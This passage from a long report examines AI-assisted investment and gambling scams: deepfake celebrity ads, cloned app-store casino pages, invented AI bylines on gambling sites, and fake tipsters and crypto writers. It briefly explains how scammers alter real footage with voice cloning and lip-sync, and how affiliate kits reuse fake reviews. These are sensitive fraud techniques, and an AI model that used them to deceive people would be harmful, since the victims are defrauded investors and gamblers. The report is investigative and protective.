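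The lawsuit has had little visible result. In May 2026, the legal news service Law360's page on the case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Morocoin Tech Corp. et al* (2025), listed nothing after the original filing. One of the clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, has lost a separate case over a false form it filed to pass as an investment adviser. A Colorado court entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not contest the claim, and ordered the club to pay $1,182,254 (SEC, 2026). The SEC may have trouble collecting, because the firm that actually occupied the club's supposed Denver office had never heard of it. In June, the SEC won another default judgment, against the people and companies behind a supposed crypto platform called NanoBit, 21 months after suing them (SEC, 2026).

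### New names for the same scheme

*SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SEC sued four supposed advisers and four fake trading platforms in November 2026. According to the SEC, each adviser worked with one platform for about six months, then both disappeared and the next pair took over. Together they took at least $37 million from more than 1,500 Americans between August 2024 and May 2026. The SEC believes that the people named in the company filings and WhatsApp chats are fictitious, and it traced money from all four pairs to the same cryptocurrency addresses. No court has ruled on these allegations.

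These advisers began with tips on real American shares, which investors bought through their own brokerage accounts. Any early profit was real, and the investor could check it. A member of the OPCOPRO group could have tested its experts by asking for a tip before the market opened, but these advisers could have passed that test whenever the market happened to rise.

In September 2026, the SEC filed two more lawsuits, over platforms called Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that the platforms took in more than $15 million combined and that supposed fellow investors posted about their big gains in the chats. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) adds that the people behind Cryptoaiml posed as real advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities, two established financial firms. OPCOPRO was exposed partly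 because its invented experts had no history, whereas a victim who looks up an impersonated adviser will find a real career.

Official filings are also easy to fake. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) announces charges against 38 entities that allegedly used the same adviser form as AI Investment Education Foundation to pass as legitimate American firms.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, has recorded a sharp rise in complaints about fake investment groups since autumn 2023. The rise began within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the complaints do not show how the scammers wrote their messages. FINRA's *Investor Alert* also cites a July 2025 FBI notice reporting that complaints mentioning "ramp-and-dump" fraud had increased by at least 300% compared with 2024.

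In a ramp-and-dump, scammers hold shares in a small but real company and use the group to persuade members to buy them. The members' purchases push up the price, so until the scammers sell, members see real profits in real brokerage accounts, and their screenshots of those profits are authentic.

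## Invented endorsers in paid ads for trading platforms and casinos

Some members of the Morocoin clubs joined through deepfake ads in which a well-known person appeared to recommend a way to make money. Such ads lead either to a fake trading platform, whose operators keep whatever customers deposit, or to an online casino that pays the advertiser for each new customer. The two kinds of ad can look much alike on a phone, but a fake platform earns most from people who deposit repeatedly, while a casino advertiser can make a living from many people who each deposit a small amount once.

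### New words for a real clip

"Quantum AI" is a sham trading platform that supposedly makes money for its customers automatically. In one video, a fake Elon Musk says his team created the software and that it has a 91% success rate. *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers the campaign up to mid-2024 and explains how the scammers made most of the videos.

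They started with genuine footage, such as a stage talk or a television interview, and wrote a new script for it. A speech generator then read the script aloud. Such a generator can imitate a person by extracting the recognisable features of their voice, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, from a recording, and famous people have hours of recordings online. Finally, a lip-sync tool found the face in each frame, replaced the area around the mouth with one shaped to match the sound, and blended the patch into the picture.

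The stage, the audience and the speaker's gestures are real, so only the mouth and the words can make a viewer suspicious. But the original clip still exists, and finding it can expose the alteration. *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme*, Ramsey's article for the British consumer group Which?, describes a podcast video in which the influencer Andrew Tate appears to say that an automatic trading tool first made him a millionaire. Which? traced the footage to several identical clips of Tate and concluded that someone had altered it.

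The method lets one group of scammers change its endorser from country to country. Unit 42 found campaigns in seven languages, most of which targeted only one country each. Singaporeans saw Lee Hsien Loong, their former prime minister. Italians saw Giorgia Meloni promoting a nonexistent state investment programme called FinInvest, and the French saw the head of the energy company TotalEnergies offering a giveaway. Unit 42 thinks one group ran many of these campaigns, because the campaigns used similar techniques and stored their videos on the same few domains, which apparently served no other purpose.

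A newsreader can be more useful to scammers than a celebrity, because a newsreader can report other people's gains as fact without recommending anything. One video promoted a giveaway falsely attributed to KazMunayGas, the state oil and gas company, by showing an altered Kazakh news anchor reporting on the payments. In Britain, scammers have made deepfakes of Sky News presenters.

Some videos contain no recommendation. Martin Lewis, the founder of the British website MoneySavingExpert, warned his followers about a deepfake that showed his wife, the broadcaster Lara Lewington, being attacked by an "immigrant", supposedly because "Martin Lewis' Quantum AI scheme" had refused someone entry. The story implies that Lewis has a scheme and that people are desperate to join it.

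### The call after the form

Quantum AI ads lead to a page with a video and a form for a name, email address and phone number, rather than straight to a payment. On the site Which? examined, visitors had to watch an apparently AI-made video before they could check for "available spots".

According to Unit 42, a caller then asks for about $250 to open access to the platform. In an earlier investigation, Which? gave the scammers its own details and received many sales calls asking for £200 to £250. On some calls, its staff could hear other calls in the background, which suggests a room full of salespeople.

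After using the video to get a customer's phone number, the scammers call and have the customer download an app, where a dashboard shows small profits. They press for larger deposits and may let the customer withdraw a little to build trust. When the customer tries to take out the rest, they demand a withdrawal fee or invent a tax problem, and may lock the account.

Computers looked up each web domain in Unit 42's collection about 114,000 times on average, but these lookups do not show how many people visited the sites or were scammed. The number of active domains grew from 7 in July 2023 to 175 in June 2024. Domains stayed in use for 142 days on average, which is long for a scam site.

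The ads themselves reach fewer people. The five that Which? found on Facebook and Instagram had reached 11,840 accounts in total when Which? wrote about them. Meta, which owns both platforms, said its systems had already removed a few of the posts automatically.

### Nomani and its numbers

In 2024, the Slovak security company ESET tracked a family of investment scams that it named Nomani. The ads imitate local news outlets and other organisations, using Elon Musk in North America and Lufthansa or the CDU, a political party, in Germany. Others carry made-up product names, such as Quantum Bumex or Immediate Mator, which the scammers change often. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, also describes low-quality deepfake video testimonials in which the speaker keeps repeating the same keywords.

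The scammers run the ads from fake accounts and from real ones they have hijacked, including an actor's account with 300,000 followers. A hijacked account is itself social proof, because its followers are genuine and chose to follow it.

As with Quantum AI, the aim is to collect a phone number. Callers try to sign the victim up to a fake investment, but they may also talk the victim into taking out a loan or installing software that gives them control of the victim's device, so someone with $250 in the bank can lose much more than that. Further demands for fees or personal data follow, and Digital Watch's *Nomani investment scam spreads across social media* adds that the criminals often return for a second scam, posing as Europol or INTERPOL.

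ESET's detections of Nomani rose 335% between the first and second halves of 2024. In its threat report for the second half of 2025, ESET (2025) noted better deepfakes, signs that AI had generated some phishing sites, and increasingly short ad campaigns designed to avoid detection. Detections rose 62% in 2025 as a whole but fell in the second half. ESET describes the decline as slight in its summary, while Digital Watch puts it at 37%.

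If the 62% compares whole years and the 37% compares the two halves of 2025, ESET detected about a quarter fewer Nomani scams in late 2025 than in late 2024, even as the deepfakes improved. There may have been fewer ads, or ESET may have missed short-lived ones, but the figures don't show which. They also count only what ESET's software detects on its customers' devices. That may be why BetaNews' *Social media deepfake scams push fraudulent investment schemes* lists Slovakia and Czechia among the five countries with the most detections in 2024, alongside the much larger Japan, Canada and Spain.

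### The winner nobody knows

The account that posted the altered Tate clip had also posted videos that Which? said appeared to be entirely AI-generated. They told the story of someone who had made "$80,000 in just one week".

An invented endorser has some advantages over a celebrity for a scammer. Martin Lewis can tell his Instagram followers that he has nothing to do with Quantum AI, but an invented winner can't complain about an ad, and investigators have no original clip to find. Viewers may also find it easier to picture themselves as a lucky stranger than as Elon Musk.

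Unit 42 says scammers might previously have paid actors to play clients who had profited. It found criminals selling made-to-order deepfake videos, typically for $60 to $500. First payments of $250 from two victims would cover a $500 video, excluding the cost of the ads. Scammers can also reuse a video, and Unit 42 found the same one on several domains at once.

Much of the supposed evidence around the videos needed no AI. A caption on a deepfake of the Canadian businessman Kevin O'Leary said that Canadians were leaving their jobs thanks to a trading bot, and a subtitle promised at least 27,000 Canadian dollars a month. A banner on the Singaporean page was about turning $250 into $9,000. One registration page linked from the Kazakh giveaway had a user comment describing a quick money transfer. Anyone can type such a comment in a few seconds, and the page's owner decides which comments appear.

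Reviews on Facebook are slightly harder to fake, because Facebook controls the accounts and dates. The page that ran the Quantum AI ads had 69 positive reviews. Only one contained any words, and 64 had appeared on the same day. Many of the reviewers had left dozens of positive reviews on other pages, which suggests that someone sells reviews in bulk. A language model could have written 69 different, plausible reviews almost for free, so the scammers evidently thought a high rating was enough. The address on the page belonged to an unrelated company in London.

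### One kit and twenty casinos

Casino advertisers have faked app stores as well as the reviews in them. Malwarebytes' *FriendlyDealer mimics official app stores to push unvetted gambling apps* (2026) describes a campaign on at least 1,500 domains, each with a page that imitates Google Play or Apple's App Store. All of them run on one kit, a web application that takes all its content from a single configuration file, so the same code can advertise a different casino with a different file.

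The operators made at least twenty brands this way. The most common was Tower Rush, with 189 copies, followed by Chicken Road with 97. Another 43 copies advertised BEAST GAMES: ICE FISHING, supposedly from the YouTube star MrBeast. The only sign of his endorsement is a name in the space where an app store shows the developer.

Android users see a fake Google Play page and iPhone users see a fake App Store page, each in the phone's usual typeface. Ads tapped on Facebook or Instagram open in that app's own browser, which cannot install anything, so the kit reopens the page in Chrome or Safari. The kit may offer a small casino game before the fake store appears. The page disables zooming, which makes it harder to inspect.

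When an Android user taps "Install", Chrome displays its real installation prompt. Accepting it installs a progressive web app, a website with its own icon that opens like an ordinary app. Android does not give its usual warning about unknown sources, and earlier research found that the phone's settings may list Google Play as the source of such an app. Opening the app sends the user to a casino through an affiliate link. The app was never in Google Play, so its operators, unlike the makers of OPCOPRO's app, did not have to get it past Google's reviewers.

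The reviews on these pages are part of the same kit. Malwarebytes found identical usernames, profile photographs, comments and "developer" replies under different casinos. A visitor who sees only one casino has no reason to check whether the same customer praises another. On Facebook, the dates of the Quantum AI reviews showed that they were fake, but the operator of a fake store also writes the dates.

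Malwarebytes traced the money to affiliate networks. Casinos reportedly pay $50 to $400 for each customer who makes a deposit. At those rates, one depositor per domain across 1,500 domains would bring in $75,000 to $600,000. When a regulator or browser blocks a domain, the operators can set up another in minutes. Netcraft's *Branded Gambling Campaigns*, which covers similar ads, gives typical payments of $50 to $350, although Netcraft, a security company, could not verify the exact terms.

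The ads in Netcraft's study claim that a familiar company has launched its own slot machine game, under a name such as "[Brand] Slots". Some feature testimonials from supposed big winners, and all lead to the usual copied app store page. *Fake Google Play Store Pages Use Trusted Brand Names*, by the forum user Brownie2019, describes what appears to be the same campaign, in which a few ads have AI-generated video of apparent staff or company premises.

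### FameBait's celebrities

The largest count so far comes from the security firm CTM360, whose findings the news site BleepingComputer reported in December 2026. In a year of research up to 24 November 2026, CTM360 found over 36,000 pages that posed as app stores or promoted the casinos, across more than 10,000 web addresses. It named the campaign FameBait. The ads used AI-generated images of MrBeast, the boxer and influencer Jake Paul and the musician Post Malone, and claimed that these men had just launched casinos. None had any connection with the sites.

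Xcelcor's *MrBeast casino app ad?* (2026) follows the scheme from the ad to the payment. One ad, which read "Claim your $450 now", opened a copied app store page with a verification tick, a download count, star ratings typed in by the operators, and scripted reviews. Tapping "Install" added a web app to the phone while a fake progress bar imitated a download. The app asked for permission to send notifications, and asked again every 72 hours unless the user blocked it.

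Alerts about bonuses and waiting jackpots then led to a casino's sign-up page, which requested a date of birth and card details and encouraged deposits in cryptocurrency. According to Pixel Magazine's *Mais de 36 mil falsas lojas Google Play e App Store* (2026), a Portuguese report on the campaign, the alerts keep arriving after the original site has gone, and the operators can make each one open any site they like.

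Pixel Magazine also reports that 96.6% of cases used the same copied Google Play template. More than 35,000 of the pages imitated Google Play, and just over 1,100 imitated the App Store. FameBait's size therefore mainly reflects how often the template was copied. CTM360 did not say how many people installed the apps or how much they lost.

Several other firms have found similar methods. NordVPN, which sells privacy software, describes a web app scam called BetterLinks, and DomainTools' *Pay to Lose* covers hundreds of copied Google Play pages with fake reviews, although some of those pages delivered real Android apps. Each firm counts what it sees and gives it a different name. The year covered by the FameBait count includes the month in which Malwarebytes published its research, and both campaigns used MrBeast, so some of the same pages may be in both totals and adding them together would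 be a mistake.

CyberSec24's *Fake App Store Pages Push Celebrity Casino Scams* (2026) advises people to search for the app in the real store. This protects against copied store pages, but not against an app like OPCOPRO's, which got into the real stores. Ahmed's *Google Play Early Access Abused by Thousands of Suspicious Android Apps* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found suspicious apps in Google Play's Early Access programme, and that deepfake ads were among the methods used to promote such apps.

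### Commission and theft

The people behind Quantum AI keep the customer's first $250 and everything the customer pays after that. Their income depends on how much each victim can pay, so a team of persuasive callers is worth paying for. An affiliate on a fixed fee needs only the first deposit, and copying one template across a thousand domains is a cheaper way to get it than phoning people. According to CTM360, FameBait's operators earn money for every deposit as well as for every player, which would explain why they put so much effort into notifications.

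A casino promoted through fake endorsements may still be real. Malwarebytes describes the sites behind FriendlyDealer as unregulated, with no age checks or deposit limits, but does not report whether they pay their winners. Some may be offshore casinos that pay anyone who brings them customers. The casinos behind FameBait look worse, because CTM360 found that they blocked withdrawals until the player deposited more, and offered larger bonuses for larger deposits. Genuine casinos often attach conditions to bonus money, but demanding a fresh deposit before a player can withdraw resembles the invented fees at the end of the Quantum AI scheme.

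The existence of an affiliate programme also does not show that the casino it advertises is real. Krebs on Security (2025) investigated Gambler Panel, a Russian-language programme that supplied its partners with fake casino software and a guide to keeping victims playing. All players eventually lost everything they had put in. Gambler Panel offered affiliates up to 70% of the profits, about twice the share that ordinary bookmakers pay, which a casino can afford if it never pays out. Affiliates may not know whether the casino paying them is real, and players find out only when they try to withdraw money.

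### Which parts needed AI

| Campaign | AI use that researchers reported | Work done by templates or people |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum AI | Generated speech and matched lips on real footage; apparently the whole of the $80,000 story | Wordless bulk reviews, sales calls, a dashboard of false profits |
| Nomani | Deepfake testimonials; signs of AI-made websites | Hijacked accounts, shared page templates, phone calls |
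| FriendlyDealer | None | One kit for at least twenty brands, with the same reviews under each |
| FameBait | Still images of celebrities in the ads | One store template in 96.6% of cases, hand-typed ratings, scripted reviews |

The evidence of AI use is strongest for the altered celebrity videos, because investigators can compare the fake with the original clip. It is weaker for the $80,000 winner, whom Which? judged by appearance, and for Nomani's websites, where ESET reports only signs of AI use. Malwarebytes examined FriendlyDealer's code and pages, but the developers could have used an AI model to write either without leaving a trace. They would have needed at most one set of reviews, since they used the same ones everywhere.

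In the altered videos, AI also gave scammers something they could not easily have bought before. They could hire an actor to play a satisfied customer, but not one who could pass for the president of Singapore in a familiar television studio. FameBait's still pictures are a smaller change, because scammers could always put a celebrity's photograph beside an invented quotation. None of the researchers compared how many people responded to ads with and without a deepfake, so any estimate of how much the famous face helps scammers is a guess.

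Some casino promoters still use the older method of taking real people's identities. *The Guardian* found 28 websites that promoted unlicensed casinos with the names and photographs of at least six British academics who study gambling harm, according to *Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026).

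## Fake tipsters and invented betting writers

The casino sites that took academics' names used real people's reputations, but other gambling promoters have used AI to invent people, including football fans, betting analysts, Instagram models and YouTube presenters. Most of these characters never claim to have won anything. They look like ordinary people for whom betting is a normal part of life, which gives readers who believe they are real another reason to think it could be part of their own lives.

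### Football fans on X

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts that used its models, through an Israel-based startup, to run fake sports fans on X. OpenAI's *Bet Bot* (2024) describes how the operators used the models to write biographies, research which accounts to follow, analyse other people's posts and draft replies in English. The fake fans had sports banners and, typically, AI-generated faces, and some claimed to live in Manchester or Liverpool. Most of the X accounts were created in December 2023 or June 2024.

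In public, the fake fans talked about sport. The operators picked a short conversation that several people had already joined and had one of the fans add a comment. "Ollie Smith" joined in after England played Slovakia at the European Championship on 30 June 2024. A few posts touched on politics but expressed no consistent opinion, which OpenAI took to be part of the disguise. The text that seemed intended for private messages was nearly always about gambling. Some of it included shortened links, which hide their destination, and every link OpenAI followed went to an online gambling site.

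OpenAI could read the operators' requests, as it could with the Cambodian chat groups, so AI's part in Bet Bot is well established. OpenAI knows much less about the results, and does not know whether anyone clicked the links. It could not see private messages on X, although some requests contained what looked like a stranger's replies over several exchanges. Many of those strangers doubted the links or said they did not gamble online.

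The fan accounts' follower counts were usually in the single or low double digits, and many of the followers were other fan accounts from the same operation. The operators gave several accounts, including one named KobeBryantJohnson, the same generated portrait, even though the main advantage of generated faces is that each account can have a different one.

### Betting analysts on borrowed websites

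Clickout Media, a British company that calls itself a marketing agency and also trades as Finixio, reaches readers by putting its writers on websites that already have an audience. Waugh (2026) investigated the company for Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, in *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*.

Google tends to rank a page higher if it appears on a well-established website, so a list of recommended casinos on a 20-year-old video game site can appear above the same list on a new one. Marketers who exploit this call it "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). Clickout buys such sites, or makes deals with them, and adds articles that link to casinos. Kristoffer Holten, an SEO specialist whom Press Gazette links to the company, said on a 2023 podcast that firms like it can take up to 35% of the losses of gamblers they send to casinos.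 He said they spent up to a few million dollars on a single site. When Google notices and removes a site from its results, Clickout usually abandons it. Former employees told Waugh that this had happened to hundreds of sites.

In February 2026 the company dismissed staff at three gaming sites, Videogamer, The Escapist and Esports Insider. Waugh's *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (2026) puts the number at up to 20. Managers had told staff to reapply for jobs training AI "writers". One of the new names on Videogamer was Brian Merrygold, supposedly "an experienced iGaming [online gambling] and sports betting analyst". A review of the horror game *Resident Evil Requiem* under his name reached Metacritic, which combines critics' scores. Metacritic deleted the review and dropped Videogamer.

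Waugh ran the new writers' portraits and articles through classifiers, programs that estimate whether AI made something. *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI* reports a separate eight-month investigation by the games news site Aftermath, whose reporter also compared the writers with outside records.

| Check | Who it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IdentifAI, an image classifier | Merrygold; Callum Mercer; later Isabella Torres, Steve Adams and Matthew Bancroft on three sports sites | All five portraits AI-made |
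| Pangram, a text classifier | Merrygold and Mercer | Articles AI-written, as was Merrygold's biography |
| Name of the portrait file | Merrygold; Tanaka Haruto of GamesHub | "ChatGPT-Image-Oct-20-2025"; "Gemini_Generated_Image" |
| University records | Benny Carter of Videogamer, "MA in Media and Communications" from Oxford | No record of him, and no such course |
| Portraits compared over time | Maelis Hartley of GamesHub | A different face within weeks |

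The file names are better evidence than the classifier scores, because a classifier can be wrong and nobody has an obvious reason to name a real photograph after ChatGPT. The date in Merrygold's file also matches when Clickout began running Videogamer. Oxford's answer shows that Carter's biography is false, but not whether AI wrote it. Aftermath found no clear sign of whether AI had written the articles under Hartley's name.

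Hartley, who was apparently invented, published more than 100 articles on GamesHub, all about gambling. Her first post on X shared a guide to American online casinos. The only reply, "Nice one, Maelis! Really solid roundup", came from Ella Wren, whose profile described her as an editor at GamesHub. Wren also appears to have been invented. She had joined X the same month as Hartley, and her portrait was in a gallery of apparently AI-made faces that a freelance writer came across in GamesHub's publishing system.

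### Wrong scores and casino rankings

By June 2026 the new bylines had reached football. Waugh's *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (2026) covers She Kicks, the website of Britain's oldest women's football magazine, and two other sports sites that Clickout had bought. Isabella Torres was among the new writers at She Kicks. The site's report on the Women's FA Cup final gave the score as 2-0 when Manchester City had beaten Brighton 4-0. It named the wrong scorers, described players who were not in the teams, and quoted a manager who had left City the year before. Waugh could find the quotes elsewhere only in a reprint of the same report. She Kicks quickly took the page down. Another article said Liverpool's manager was a man who had left the club and since died. A Sportscasting story about the England player Declan Rice added remarks that were not in the *British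 Vogue* interview it was based on.

Anyone can check a football score in seconds. The same sites' bylines also appeared on articles about betting and casinos, where readers cannot check claims about which casino pays out fastest or treats its customers best against an official result. A wrong score is therefore useful evidence about the casino pages, because it suggests that nobody read the site's articles before publication.

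The casino pages also reach people who are particularly easy to harm. In March the front page of Football Blog carried a large article on the best "non-Gamstop" casinos, by a writer whose portrait IdentifAI rated as wholly AI-made. These casinos are outside Gamstop's self-exclusion scheme, so anyone searching for the term may be trying to get around their own ban. Google had apparently removed Esports Insider from its results that month, but Clickout appealed, and by June the site was the first British result for "non-gamstop casino". The SEO company Ahrefs estimated that the site had 418,000 visits a month. Neither Waugh nor Aftermath tested whether an invented byline makes readers more likely to sign up. The high ranking probably matters more to sign-ups, and the byline may mostly serve to make the page look like journalism.

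### Clickout's answer, and a real writer's name

Clickout did not answer Press Gazette's questions in February, March or June, or any of Aftermath's. In July it replied briefly, "We use AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits," and said it was improving its AI agents and its editing. Internal screenshots seen by Aftermath partly support this, because they show editors labelling articles by how much AI they used, and most of The Escapist's work was still labelled "Human Dominant". Clickout did not explain the invented biographies in the reply or say who had checked the cup final report.

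The reply came after Clickout had dealt with a case involving a real writer, Ben Touati, who wrote for its German sites until March 2026. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that in late May Touati found five articles under his name that he had not written, all published before office hours on successive mornings. Uebler and Graf (2026), in *Webseiten kaufen, ausquetschen, veröden lassen* ("Buy websites, squeeze them dry, let them go to waste"), published in the German media magazine Übermedien, report that the articles appeared on the German edition of The Escapist. Touati made a data protection claim, and Clickout moved the articles to another byline.

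In July, 28 casino articles appeared under Touati's name on the German Esports Insider, including guides to baccarat and to casinos that take credit cards. Their last-updated dates ran from 15 May to 14 July, after Clickout had cut off his access on 9 March, so somebody else must have edited them, but the dates do not show who or what wrote the text. The evidence that AI was used in the five earlier articles is Touati's own interpretation of strange tags left in them.

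Clickout later told Press Gazette that it does not own Esports Insider, although several employees said the company ran it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline*, reports that Finixio's turnover fell from £40 million to £1.97 million in the year to September 2025. The Media Copilot, which published that article, discloses that it drafted it with AI, which Videogamer did not do for Merrygold. According to its accounts, Finixio ended all its employees' jobs at the end of 2024, yet Touati and others were still writing for Clickout's sites in 2025. The business may by then have been operating through another company or a chain of freelance contracts, which would make it harder for a regulator to find who is responsible for the invented writers.

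### Models in 1win clothes

A persona can advertise a casino without mentioning it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 23 Instagram accounts of AI-generated women wearing clothes with the logo of the gambling site 1win. Together, the accounts had more than 2 million followers. None linked to 1win. Several countries, including the United States, restrict the site.

There is good evidence that the accounts belonged together. Nineteen clearly used the same prompt templates, meaning that somebody had repeatedly given an image generator the same instructions with small changes. They also had an improbable number of followers in common, so Indicator thought one person could be running them. The 2 million total therefore counts some followers more than once, and some may not be real people.

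Indicator sent its list to Meta, which owns Instagram, and Instagram removed 21 of the accounts. Meta said the accounts had broken its rule against misrepresenting an identity to deceive people or escape enforcement. Instagram generally allows AI-made models, even though many do not disclose that they are synthetic, so the accounts did not break the rules just by being AI-made. The other two accounts stayed up and kept showing the logo.

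Nobody has shown that 1win paid for any of this. Alexandra Roberts, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Indicator that if 1win did pay, failing to disclose it would break American advertising rules. The accounts had no link to track, so an affiliate programme would have had trouble crediting them with new customers, and any payment was more likely a flat fee for displaying the logo. The accounts' operator may also have added the logo unpaid, to make the models look successful enough to have a sponsor.

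### The YouTube guides in Entain's study

In June 2026 British newspapers reported on a study that found AI-made personas promoting unlicensed gambling. The gambling company Entain, which owns Ladbrokes and Coral, commissioned the study and published its findings on 17 June, the day of England's first World Cup match. Independent researchers used publicly available material to log 72 promotions of more than 30 unlicensed sites by 44 influencers, tipsters and "clippers", who cut long gambling streams into short videos. They did this between 4 and 20 May, according to Blockport's *AI personas, fan accounts fuel unregulated UK gambling*.

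The AI personas on YouTube told British viewers how to reach sites that had left the country or restricted access from it. Blockport reports that the network behind them supplied accounts that had already passed identity checks, completed the checks on customers' behalf, and explained how to use a virtual private network, which hides the country a person connects from. Someone who looks for such a video has usually decided to gamble already, so the presenter only has to seem trustworthy enough for the viewer to buy a ready-made account from a stranger.

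Entain's release does not give the number of personas, name their channels or explain how the researchers knew that AI had made them. This case therefore has the weakest evidence of the four, although the researchers had no obvious reason to invent it.

Entain competes with the sites in the study, and within days it cited the research when calling for an immediate ban on sponsorship by unlicensed firms. It also wants action against social media platforms, search engines and payment companies. *Entain calls for action over illegal World Cup gambling promotions* (SBC News, 2026) lists Entain's letters to the Premier League, the football regulator and the office that registers trade marks. According to a second SBC News report (2026), politicians have grown numb to the industry's warnings about the black market because licensed firms have so often used those warnings to argue against regulation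 and tax.

Entain's interest is a better reason to be cautious about its phrase "industrial scale" than to doubt that the 72 promotions existed. The researchers found them in 17 days by looking for examples, which shows that such promotion exists but not how much of it a typical user sees.

The same study found at least 12 accounts on X that presented themselves as football fans or tipsters, for clubs including Arsenal, Liverpool and Manchester United, and posted identical tips at the same times. According to Blockport, they carried referral links to the site Duelbits. The researchers concluded that this was a coordinated affiliate campaign, and most of the accounts did not disclose any commercial relationship. Neither Entain nor Blockport says AI was involved, and one marketer could produce the same posts by emailing the same text to 12 account holders. Even so, City AM's *Children as young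 as 14 are being targeted by unregulated gambling firms* blames "AI-generated tipsters", a phrase that seems to merge the YouTube guides with the X accounts.

### Why proven AI tipsters are scarce

To prove that an AI-made tipster has sold predictions, an investigator would have to show that the seller is not a real person, that AI created the persona, and that customers paid for the tips. Published investigations tend to establish only one or two of these. Bet Bot's fans were certainly invented with AI, but they sent links to gambling sites and are not known to have sold tips. Merrygold, an invented betting analyst, comes closer, but a site like his earns its money from casinos, not readers.

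In India, the fact-checking organisation BOOM found sellers of cricket predictions using deepfakes of celebrities who appeared to recommend them, though the sellers themselves may well be real people. The security researcher Sourajeet Majumdar showed BOOM's reporters several Telegram channels where this happened, each with hundreds of thousands of subscribers. The sellers also offered private advice on WhatsApp, generally for a percentage of the profit. Customers who lose pay nothing, but a seller who gives his customers opposite tips will always have winners to charge.

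OECD's *AI-Powered Sports Betting Scams Lead to Financial and Privacy Harms in China* (2026), another AI-written summary, describes criminals who promoted supposedly very accurate AI predictions to draw people from social media to illegal betting sites. Like the "signals" in the Morocoin clubs, the AI made the tips sound scientific. Customers might trust tips that are openly credited to AI, so the seller has less need of an invented expert.

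Sellers could invent tipsters before they had AI. HumAngle's *The Facebook Network Using Prophecies And Disinformation To Swindle Nigerians* describes accounts with names such as Darl Kroos and Zedicus Gurufix Tipster that claimed to know the results of fixed matches. One of them, Lavelle Alexandra, opened in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It used the Guy Fawkes mask of the hacker movement Anonymous and linked to a Telegram channel.

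Buyers cannot tell these sellers apart because they see only a name, a picture, a list of past winners and today's tip. Those could come from a man with a stock photograph and a record he typed himself, a man who uses ChatGPT to tidy his messages, or a program that runs by itself. The tip may be only a team and a price, which is too short for a text classifier to judge. Buyers also learn nothing about the sender from losing tips, because honest tipsters lose too.

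AI also saves tipsters less work than it saves other sellers. It can keep private conversations going, as the romance scam experiment showed, but people buy tips because of the tipster's record, which tipsters have always been able to fake without AI. Tipsters therefore have less reason to automate their work completely, and proven cases may be scarce partly because fully automated tipsters are rare.

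Most of the companies that could tell whether AI invented a tipster are not investigating. An AI company can read its users' requests, Telegram can see how an account behaves, and a payment company knows who collects the money. British official records help little. Someone used freedom of information law to ask the Gambling Commission how many cases of influencers, streamers or affiliates promoting illegal gambling it had identified between January 2025 and April 2026. The Commission replied that its intelligence system has no such categories. It therefore cannot count the affiliates that AI invented either.

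### Crypto writers nobody can find

Investment coverage also has doubtful experts, some of them published by far more reputable outlets than Videogamer. *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities* (Waugh, May 2026) reported that Press Gazette could not confirm the existence of four cryptocurrency writers. Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind had written more than 1,000 articles between them for over 30 outlets, including *Forbes* and *HuffPost*. None of the outlets could confirm who they were, and none of the four answered. One editor had regularly exchanged emails with Jackson, who never joined a video call.

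All four had written favourably about clients of MarketAcross, an Israeli public relations firm for the cryptocurrency industry. An old website listed Kuznetsov at the same address as MarketAcross's sister company, InboundJunction. Liebkind and Aureliano promoted Gladius, a startup that had hired MarketAcross to "facilitate investor interest". Gladius raised $12.7 million from investors, who lost their money. To those investors, an article by an apparently independent financial journalist would have been a stronger endorsement than an advertisement.

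Waugh's *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (2026) added four more names in September. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the checks on one of them, Sadie Ann Williamson. She claimed to have worked for Deloitte in Sydney and Auckland and to have coached at an Auckland rugby club, but neither organisation had any record of her. InboundJunction had presented her coverage of a client as part of a campaign that produced 117 articles. Hacker Noon and Information Age removed articles by these writers.

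MarketAcross denies responsibility. Its managing partner, Itai Elizur, said that its employees do not operate any of the profiles and that the activity appears to be years old. He also mentioned, in case they were Press Gazette's source, two former employees whom the company is suing over alleged fraud. Failing to find someone does not prove they never existed, and a real person may have written the articles under a pen name, which is common in cryptocurrency.

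The headline of Harrison Dupré (2026), *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*, overstates the evidence, which points to AI only in the pictures. IdentifAI rated Kuznetsov's LinkedIn portrait and Jackson's X portrait as AI-made, but both men had used other pictures earlier, and early photographs of Kuznetsov show what appears to be a different man. Aureliano's portrait scored 0% for AI and closely resembles a chef in Tel Aviv. Liebkind's is a free Flickr photograph that Wikipedia has used to illustrate the word "hipster". Most of the articles predate ChatGPT, and a crypto journalist told Waugh that the four had appeared during the boom in new coins between 2016 and 2019.

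## Polymarket's staged wins and AI-made win screenshots

Unlike the crypto writers, whom nobody can find, the students who advertised Polymarket are real people, but their winnings were false. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) showed that the company had paid them to film bets that nobody had placed. Journalists covering the case have not reported that generative AI played any part in it.

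Polymarket is a prediction market, where customers trade contracts on questions such as whether a politician will say a certain word by a certain date. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and its price moves between $0 and $1 with demand. At 5 cents a contract, $1,000 buys 20,000 contracts, which pay $20,000 if the event happens. A modest bet on an unlikely event can therefore bring a large win, which makes a good video.

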